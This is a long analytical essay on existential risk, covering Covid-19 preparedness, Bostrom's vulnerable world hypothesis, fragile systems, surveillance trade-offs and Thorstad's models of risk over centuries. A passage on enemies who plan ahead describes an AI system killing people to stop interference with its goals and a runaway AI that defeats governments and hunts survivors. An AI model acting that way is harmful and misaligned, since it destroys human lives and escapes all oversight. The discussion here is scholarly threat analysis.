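Trust also seems to have mattered. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and territories and found fewer infections where people trusted each other and their government, and where corruption was low. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections. That is far from certain, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.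 Jehn and colleagues cite similar evidence that, outside the islands, more equal countries had fewer excess deaths.

The results for official preparedness are less consistent. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Bollyky and colleagues found that neither this index nor other preparedness scores were meaningfully associated with infection or fatality rates. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did find fewer excess deaths in high-scoring countries in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness may therefore be due to national wealth.

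Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Outside the islands, ten more points on the index predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. On the islands, deaths were low whatever the score, which could hide the benefit when researchers combine the two groups. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries also recorded more of their cases and deaths, which makes them look worse in official counts. I think preparedness probably helps, but a country with a high score still needs a government able and willing to act.

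### Would civilisation recover again?

The optimistic reading of history is that no disaster has ever stopped civilisation for good. Unlike extinction, a failed recovery would leave people behind to notice it, so the survivors' bias is less of a problem here. But the record is short. If civilisation is about 5,000 years old, the formula gives

2.3 / 5,000 = 0.00046

or one in 2,200 a year. A risk of permanent collapse as high as 4.5% per century would still have left a one in ten chance of getting this far. Even that limit assumes that the danger today is no greater than the average over those 5,000 years.

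Sceptics have good reason to doubt that assumption. For most of history, a collapse in one region left others almost untouched, and their people, crops and knowledge could later spread back. Modern cities depend on distant suppliers of food, fuel and spare parts. If those supplies stopped everywhere, cities could soon become uninhabitable, and no unaffected region would be left to send help. Survivors might also lack easily mined coal and metals, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002.

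Survivors of a collapse would have some advantages over their ancestors, including scrap metal, books and the knowledge that vaccines and electric power are possible. Nobody knows whether these would make up for the missing fuel. Interdependence between countries can help as well as harm. For example, countries that could not make Covid-19 vaccines imported them. But this only works if some countries still have working industries and supplies to spare, and a worldwide collapse could leave none that do.

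## Arguments that some dangers cannot be defended against

People can learn little from past disasters about dangers they have yet to create, and some writers doubt that any amount of preparation would be enough against those dangers. Their arguments might show that humanity can never be perfectly safe, which hardly anyone disputes. They would matter much more if they showed that humanity can't even become much safer, because trying to reduce existential risk would have little point.

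### The urn of inventions

In 2013 Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and cannot be effectively defended against. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a discovery. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) attributes this record to luck, not to wise policy.

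Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. To make one, a country needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. The authorities could try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but probably only after explosions had destroyed a few cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version of this story, people abandon the cities, live without electricity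 and risk execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology continues to develop, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

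- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Varied motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

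"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of humanity, such a death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. But the survivors might still recover, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever caused an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stronger version in which the default result is an existential catastrophe, but he mostly sets it aside. He considers it an open question whether the weaker version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

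### Four kinds of vulnerability

In 2013, Bostrom's black ball was a weapon that almost anyone could use. By 2019 he had added dangers that arise even if nobody wants destruction for its own sake.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few destructive people, once destruction is easy enough | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors with a strong incentive to do something disastrous | A nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first |
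| 2b | Very many actors, each doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | People who reasonably believe they are acting safely | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to make. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, only one such group would have to succeed.

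Type 2a could have arisen during the Cold War. From the mid-1960s, missiles on submarines helped each superpower to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first much less attractive. If submarines had been easy to find, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did. The stability of those years may have been weaker than it looked. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who believed that, for a time, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines well enough to threaten them.

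The miscalculation in the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed on a smaller scale how experts can miss a hidden danger. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

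He adds that a known risk can be as dangerous as a hidden one. Suppose the wartime physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. The danger would have come from the race to build the bomb, so more careful analysis would not have solved the problem.

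### Bostrom's two general remedies

A vulnerable world might still survive, and Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise it: stop technological development, change people's motives, improve policing, or improve global governance. He rejects halting technology completely because that would require ending nearly all invention everywhere and would itself count as permanent stagnation. Developing protective technologies first can delay the danger, but it can't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

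Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little against Type 1 dangers. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. If the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on, the chance that 8,000 people are enough is proportional to

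log₁₀(8,000) = 3.9.

Halving the residual to 4,000 lowers this to 3.6, which reduces the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%.

That leaves his two general remedies. *Preventive policing* would let states stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no punishment could deter. *Global governance* would reliably solve the most serious problems between states, even when some had strong reasons to cheat or stay out of an agreement. Policing is most useful against Type 1 dangers and global governance against Types 2a and 2b. A pathogen that anyone could make might require both, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but they offer less protection against a hidden accident, because even a well-coordinated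 world might go ahead with a technology it wrongly believed to be safe.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. If AI finds anything suspicious in the recordings, it alerts an official, who can send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or roughly 1% of the world's income. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse the system.

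### How likely is a black ball?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, questions two of the hypothesis's premises. It argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it is not clear we must assume technology will keep developing.

The point about motives is strong if devastation would take thousands of attackers, but weak if it would take only one. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The point about development is less reassuring. The hypothesis only describes what happens if technology continues to advance, but stopping that advance everywhere would be extremely hard.

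The urn can also mislead. Real inventions give clues about their dangers before anyone completes them, and one invention often leads to another. Most importantly, a ball's colour depends on what people have already drawn. A virus that would devastate today's world might do limited harm in one that could make and distribute a vaccine within days. Bostrom allows for this by treating vulnerabilities as periods that can begin and end. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the period would end when people could affordably stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or could no longer produce such explosions.

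The question is therefore whether some danger will lack an adequate defence for long enough that someone uses it. The hypothesis doesn't say when such a danger will appear, so no run of safe inventions could refute it. Nobody has identified an invention that would prove it either, and even if it is true, some defences could still be useful.

### Brittle systems

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could also collapse without drawing a black ball, because white and grey balls could be dangerous in combination. As people adopt more technologies, the systems they rely on become more dependent on one another, and a failure in one can spread to the rest. Manheim's hypothesis is that if technology develops indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

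The simplest model is a system that stops working whenever any of its N parts fails. If part *i* fails independently with probability F*ᵢ*, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F*ₙ*), with *n* = N.

With 100 parts that each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the system has a 9.5% chance of failing, almost 100 times that of any one part.

Farming is an example of how such dependence grows. A farm once needed a family, some draught animals and a blacksmith, and if something went wrong the family could often borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software running on distant servers. If the servers stopped, a dairy farmer might not know what feed was in stock or how much to order, and many other farmers would probably have the same problem at the same time.

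These dependencies can be hard to see. Car manufacturers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory. A study of manufacturing, health care and consumer goods firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

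Firms have some reason to fix such weaknesses, but they tend to buy less protection than society needs, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure does far greater damage to others. Manheim adds that moderate protection could make matters worse. If failures are rare, people build more on top of a weak system before they discover the weakness. By then the older equipment may be gone, and the people who knew how to use it may have retired.

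The hypothesis depends on several assumptions, and Manheim says that it would fail if any of these were false:

- At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient.
- Economic growth does not make resources so plentiful that large safety margins become cheap.
- Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

A collapse of the whole civilisation would also require that people rely on complex systems with no simpler replacement, that those systems last long enough to become very complicated, and that their failures spread or share a cause.

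The argument depends heavily on the word "indefinitely", because people can build in backups. If each of the 100 parts above had an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance of failure would fall from 9.5% to about 0.01%. As with layers of defence, this works only if the backup does not share the original's weakness. Manheim points out that in nature several different species often do the same job, whereas engineers usually install a second copy of the same machine. But he accepts that modern computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be.

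Most of Manheim's examples are also far less severe than the end of civilisation. When the widely used business software Salesforce failed, sales teams in many industries briefly had to stop work. This proves that failures can spread between industries, but not that they will eventually destroy all of them at once. The argument is a convincing warning that markets alone will not make civilisation robust, but it does not show that people could not make it robust if they were willing to pay.

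If Manheim is right, better policing, one of Bostrom's remedies, would not prevent a collapse that nobody intends. Restricting some technologies and coordinating between countries could help, as could funding research on technologies that make existing systems more resilient.

### Enemies who plan ahead

Food stores and shelters protect people from dangers that do not react to these defences, such as asteroids. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a danger in which someone deliberately tries to reach every last person. Such an enemy could anticipate the survivors' plans and prepare for them.

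The value of a defence depends on whether the danger is natural or an intelligent enemy. Suppose a danger could reach the survivors by any of three routes, with a 30%, 20% or 10% chance of success. A natural danger is equally likely to take any of them, but an intelligent enemy chooses the route with the 30% chance.

| Defence | Chance that a natural danger succeeds | Chance that an intelligent enemy succeeds |
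|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| Halve the chance on the most dangerous route | 15% | 20% |
| Halve it again | 12.5% | 20% |

Once an enemy has switched to another route, halving the danger on the original route a second time does nothing to stop them. The enemy can also try again after failing. Defenders therefore need to protect every route reasonably well, which takes more resources than strengthening the most obvious one.

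Shelters and stockpiles are especially weak against such an enemy because they stay in one place and hold things worth stealing. They are also hard to keep secret, more so if a shelter's residents change every year, as in Jebari's design. An enemy can also read the survival plans that researchers publish so that others can improve them.

Hunting down every survivor is much harder than starting a catastrophe. A terrorist group might be able to release a virus, but it could not search every island and submarine for people who escaped. Most attackers also want something that killing everyone would not give them, and governments can often deter those who want to stay alive. Keeping dangerous information and materials from malicious groups helps regardless of whom they want to attack.

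These reasons are much weaker if the enemy is an AI more capable than the people opposing it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They think measures designed to work after society has broken down, such as permanently occupied refuges, might improve resilience even against an intelligent enemy. Beckstead expected refuges to achieve very little against runaway AI, and his view seems more realistic if the AI has already defeated every government and has years to search for survivors. A refuge might still gain time against a weaker system that depended on damaged power stations and factories. Against a much stronger one, nearly all the protection would have to come from preventing the catastrophe or stopping it early.

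### Defences that nobody can test

People usually improve safety by trial and error. They see what goes wrong, limit the damage and prepare better for the next time. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that this cannot work for an existential catastrophe, because there would be no next time. For example, a refuge meant to save the last people on Earth might pass every drill and still fail in a real catastrophe.

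Apparent success can therefore be due to luck. The 80 years since 1945 are too short to prove that the safeguards against nuclear war are good or to rule out a high risk of extinction.

Near misses offer more evidence than a simple count of peaceful years. Suppose safeguards stop either 99% or 80% of serious crises from turning into nuclear war. If five crises have passed without a war, that record is about three times as likely with the better safeguards. After 20 crises without a war, it is about 70 times as likely. We can therefore learn how good a defence is without seeing it fail, as long as the crises are similar and the safeguards stay the same.

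People who study the same history reach very different conclusions about how likely nuclear war was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding it. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low. If an officer correctly ignores a false alarm, one historian may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that it worked.

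Smaller disasters can train people as well as inform them. During Covid-19, some islands kept the virus out for months, and their governments now have experience of closing borders. However, the way immune systems evolved suggests a reason not to rely on this kind of learning. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and usually survivable, so those with better defences outlived the others. Competition between societies could reward preparation in the same way, but only if disasters were frequent enough to make it worthwhile and mild enough to leave survivors. A country that prepares for a rare disaster may pay for protection for centuries while its rivals invest in growth or weapons. If the disaster kills everybody, no better-prepared society will be left to take over.

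This is a good account of blind selection, but people can also act on predictions. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer before the damage caused a catastrophe. Oppenheimer's study of the atmosphere before the first atomic test was also a response to a prediction. Governments act on predictions less reliably when doing so is expensive or leaves their country exposed. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

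Success against small shocks can also reduce the chances to learn, the same problem Manheim sees in rare failures. If a power company prevents every short blackout, its customers may stop keeping candles. The best response is to test whatever can be tested. Researchers can find out whether crops grow in weak light or whether 150 people can live underground for a year, but not, in advance, whether governments would share food during a ten-year famine. Plans that depend on such sharing therefore deserve less confidence.

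### When protection becomes the danger

In 2013 Bostrom warned that badly run efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe could make one more likely. Leaders could use speculative dangers to justify attacks on other countries, oppressive security agencies or limits on the liberties that keep societies "free and sane". In a note, he suggested that people could reduce this problem by worrying less about smaller risks, such as an occasional terrorist attack, as they worry more about existential ones.

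The remedies Bostrom discussed in 2019 could make a despotic government harder to overthrow. Constant surveillance would help such a government detect a rebellion before it started. A world government would be a single point of failure, since no independent country would remain to demonstrate a better way of living. Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a future ruler would only have to switch those powers on.

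Bostrom proposes to reduce the risk through "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical obstacle to such a design, but leaves open whether people could build one and keep its safeguards intact for generations.

Emergency powers would also require an extremely accurate way to identify plotters. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose again that there are 8,000 potential plotters among eight billion people. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would lead to the arrest of eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Reducing that to a hundred would require a test that wrongly flagged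 only one in 10,000. And if the test missed one plotter in 1,000, eight would remain free, which would be too many if one could cause devastation. Mass imprisonment could also turn some of its victims into plotters.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that giving power to a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that critics often overlook how conditional Bostrom's position is. Bostrom says that mass surveillance would be necessary if there were a technology, such as a pathogen, that one malicious person could use to kill billions. He adds that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the harms.

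The commenter is right about Bostrom's position, but the condition is less reassuring than it sounds. Bostrom argues that a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments would therefore have to build it before knowing whether they needed it, and everyone would face the risk of tyranny even if the urn contained no black ball.

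The low threshold for "devastation" also matters, because a disaster can meet it without causing permanent ruin. Suppose that without surveillance, devastation is 90% likely, but only one such disaster in 20 leads to permanent ruin. The existential risk is then 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. A surveillance system that prevented every disaster but had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would save an enormous number of lives but more than double the existential risk. If the black ball would kill everyone, the system would clearly be safer. The case for such drastic measures therefore depends heavily on the stronger version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom sets aside.

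Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of tyranny, by making a hastier and more dangerous one unnecessary. This is plausible, because frightened governments would probably build some kind of surveillance system after the first attack. But it is a better argument for designing and testing safeguards now than for building the whole system now, since the wrong people could take control of a finished system before any black ball appeared.

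### How far partial protection can go

In practice, Bostrom would begin with more modest measures. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories and keep track of dangerous materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everyone being able to buy a machine to make it at home. Measures like these work best when a technology is new and only specialists can use it. They would not stop every black ball, and their protection might not last.

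Temporary protection can still be very valuable. Suppose a new technology creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until somebody develops a defence. If the defence takes two years, the total risk is

1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%.

If the defence takes one year, the risk is only 11%. Researchers could achieve this by finding the defence a year sooner or by delaying the dangerous technology for a year. Neither would require a world government or making everyone wear a camera.

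Partial measures are much less satisfactory if no defence ever arrives. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe reaches 70% after ten years. Cutting the monthly chance to 0.1% would lower the ten-year chance to 11%, but humanity would still need a way to end the danger.

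## Whether risk can be kept low for many centuries

The case for putting existential risk first depends on humanity having an enormous future, which requires it to survive every century on the way. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives, is based on humanity lasting another billion years, or ten million centuries. With a 1% risk of extinction in each century, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a million. Defences that worked for a century and then failed might still save billions of people, but they would secure very little of the future in Bostrom's estimate.

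### A model with constant risk

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad worked out what this means for the value of reducing risk, starting from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He published a revised version of the argument as *High risk, low reward* (2023).

The model's three assumptions are that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

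Let V be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced before, which is worth V. Therefore

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

which gives

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

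Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the action is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because when risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save. Even eliminating all risk for a century (f = 1) is worth only as much as one century.

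Going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%, so it may be fairer to compare percentage points. This makes matters worse for anyone who thinks the risk is high, because a percentage point is then worth less:

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from taking one percentage point off this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
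| 10% | 9v | 0.5v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.5v | 1v |

People usually argue for work on existential risk by saying how great the danger is. In this model, that argument either makes no difference or weakens their case.

The gains are still large by ordinary standards. Since v stands for the value of a hundred years of life for everyone, 0.05v equals five years of life for everyone. But the model does not support the idea that the tiniest reductions in risk are worth more than anything else. Eight billion people live about 800 billion years between them in a century, so cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

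Making the reduction last helps less than one might expect. Halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v. Cutting it by 90%, to 2%, in every century would raise the value to 49v. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries but leaving it at 20% afterwards would add 10v.

### When later centuries are worth more

It is unrealistic to assume that every century has the same value, since later centuries may have more people living better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore lets the value of the nth century from now grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. Growth in proportion to n³ might describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a fixed speed. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

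| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v | 50v |
| n² × v | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| n³ × v | 60.5v | About 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk, and does so much more when the risk is low. A civilisation with a 20% risk per century will probably not survive until its best centuries.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, raises a possibility that these curves leave out. Advanced technology might create enormous value quickly, perhaps through large numbers of happy digital minds, so that a civilisation could achieve a great deal even if it later destroyed itself. As an invented example, suppose that every century after this one is worth 1,000v and the risk stays at 20%. Surviving this century is then worth v + 4 × 1,000v, or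 4,001v, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 40v instead of 0.05v.

A sudden jump in value can therefore justify reducing risk even if humanity never becomes safe. But the jump has to come soon, because at a 20% risk per century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. Anyone who rests the case on digital minds, instead of on humanity becoming safe, must assume that those minds would be conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be.

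### A time of perils

The result also changes if the risk is high now but soon falls. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and 9,999v for the centuries after it, or 10,000v in all. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 100v, 2,000 times as much as under a constant risk of 20%.

Thorstad calls the idea that risk will fall in this way the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Sagan imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they may do and pass safely through the danger, while others perish.

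For the hypothesis to support the largest claims about existential risk, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
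| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only this weekend and has a long life ahead after that, while the other faces it for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

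Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state, reached after the period of danger, in which existential risk is low and stays low. The risk does not have to reach zero. If it were 20% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Reducing risk slowly is much less effective. If the risk were one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on, humanity would have about a one in 2.5 million chance of lasting a billion years, and the expected value of its future over that period would be only 58v. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth about 0.7v. Humanity could therefore become steadily safer and still be unlikely to reach the kind of future Bostrom had in mind.

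### Why the risk might fall

Most people who think existential risk is high attribute it to new technology, which has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain what will change to reduce it.

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century.

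Thorstad finds these hopes reasonable but far too vague to support a several-thousandfold drop in risk. A country with 5% of the world's people has reason to care about 5% of the harm from a global disaster. A united world would have reason to care about all of it, or 20 times as much, but cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% means reducing it by a factor of 2,000. Patience has a similar problem, because voters may reject a government that cares much more about the distant future than they do.

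The calculation about unity measures how much more a united world would care, not how much safer it would be. Such a world would have no rival states to start a nuclear war or race each other to build dangerous weapons, so some risks might almost disappear. But it would still have terrorists and careless laboratories, and its government might become the permanent tyranny Bostrom warned about.

**Economic growth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic model in 2020 in which the risk at any time is

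δ × Cᵋ / Hᵝ

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the risk unchanged, but doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves it. As people grow richer, another gadget adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense for them to move workers and research from consumption to safety. Under some conditions the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero so fast that humanity may survive for billions of years.

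Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the dangers people worry about most. Burning more fuel makes the climate more dangerous, but the risks from AI and engineered viruses come mainly from advances in technology. One can't simply replace consumption with technology as the source of risk in Aschenbrenner's model and expect the same result, because technology also produces the safety measures. Safety research can itself be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, so Ord thinks developing one now would be a bad idea.

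The model also assumes that society spends its resources in the best possible way, but countries that are tempted to leave the cost of safety to others will spend too little. These objections leave Aschenbrenner's conclusion unproved. They don't remove the incentive he describes, because rich people generally pay more to avoid dying. Whether they will pay enough, and in time, depends on politics, which the model doesn't include.

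**Settlement of space.** If five settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be one in 100,000. Even if space settlement becomes feasible, however, this independence is hard to achieve. A second planet would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next hundred years at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad asks why a machine that had taken over the Earth could not deal with a few colonists on Mars.

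Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, since nothing can travel faster than light and a warning might arrive years ahead of the danger. But they would take a long time to build. If humanity has to survive 50 centuries at 20% risk per century before it is safe, the table above shows that eventual safety adds almost nothing to the value of acting now.

A civilisation that had reached technological maturity, with nearly every feasible technology already developed, would have few dangerous discoveries left to make. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes "state risks", such as asteroid impacts, which last as long as humanity stays in some condition, from "step risks", such as building the first superintelligence, which come with a change and end when it is complete. If most of today's danger comes from a few such steps, total risk should fall once humanity has taken them.

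The distinction shows how risk could be high this century and low later. But the dangerous steps may not stop soon, and they may leave lasting dangers behind. Inventing nuclear weapons was one such step, and the weapons have been a danger ever since. A mature civilisation would have every feasible weapon, so it would be safe only if it could defend against them or control their use.

### Advanced AI as the way out

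Many people who believe in a time of perils expect AI to end it. *Charting the precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual argument that humanity will be on course for a very long and valuable future if it builds advanced AI that shares its aims. On this argument, if humanity fails, a catastrophe will probably kill everyone or permanently limit what humanity can do.

*High risk, low reward* mentions this argument only in a footnote, which cites Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. The footnote sets the suggestion aside because the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. The paper's main result, that a high risk supports the astronomical claims only if the risk soon falls, does not depend on what would make it fall. But the omission is a serious gap, because the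 paper's conclusion that the time of perils lacks good support needs an answer to the argument that most influences people who believe in it.

AI could plausibly reduce several risks at once. It might detect new pathogens and design vaccines quickly, or stop anyone from building a hostile rival AI. The self-copying AI that MacAskill and Assadi describe could keep these protections in place for a very long time.

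The same stability could preserve a world dictatorship. Thorstad's model leaves out catastrophes of that kind, so low later risk in his tables does not necessarily mean a good outcome. AI can support the case for a safe future only if people can make it powerful and trustworthy.

A participant in the discussion that began with Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked why people who are very pessimistic about AI don't give up on it and help the poor instead. If surviving the arrival of AI is worth 10,000v, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 100v, whether that chance is 90% or 10%. Pessimism about surviving AI therefore doesn't reduce the value of making it safer. Pessimism about all the centuries that follow does, because it lowers the value of surviving AI in the first place.

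### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad extended his criticism in a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), where he argues that well-known calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing risk because they confuse two kinds of risk, examine one danger at a time, and assume too many future people.

The first mistake is to treat cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a long period, as if it were as easy to change as the risk in the present century. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for a millionth of one percentage point is correct only if the cut raises humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. A tiny cut in cumulative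 risk may therefore require a very large cut in the risk per century, sustained for millions of centuries.

Keeping risk low for many centuries would require cooperation between generations that never meet. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would be tempted to leave the sacrifice to its successors, and none could punish a later one for breaking the agreement. Thorstad also asks whether it would be right to bind people who had no say.

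The problem is less severe if safety can come from changes that don't need repeating. Once people eradicate a disease, later generations don't have to do it again, although they still have to guard any laboratory samples. A safe future is more plausible if it depends on many such changes rather than on every generation being unusually unselfish.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything one is not working to prevent. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its size. They assumed that without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this cost assuming that total risk is 20% per century and that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century.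 The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it was $1,800 to $5,000. He compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities.

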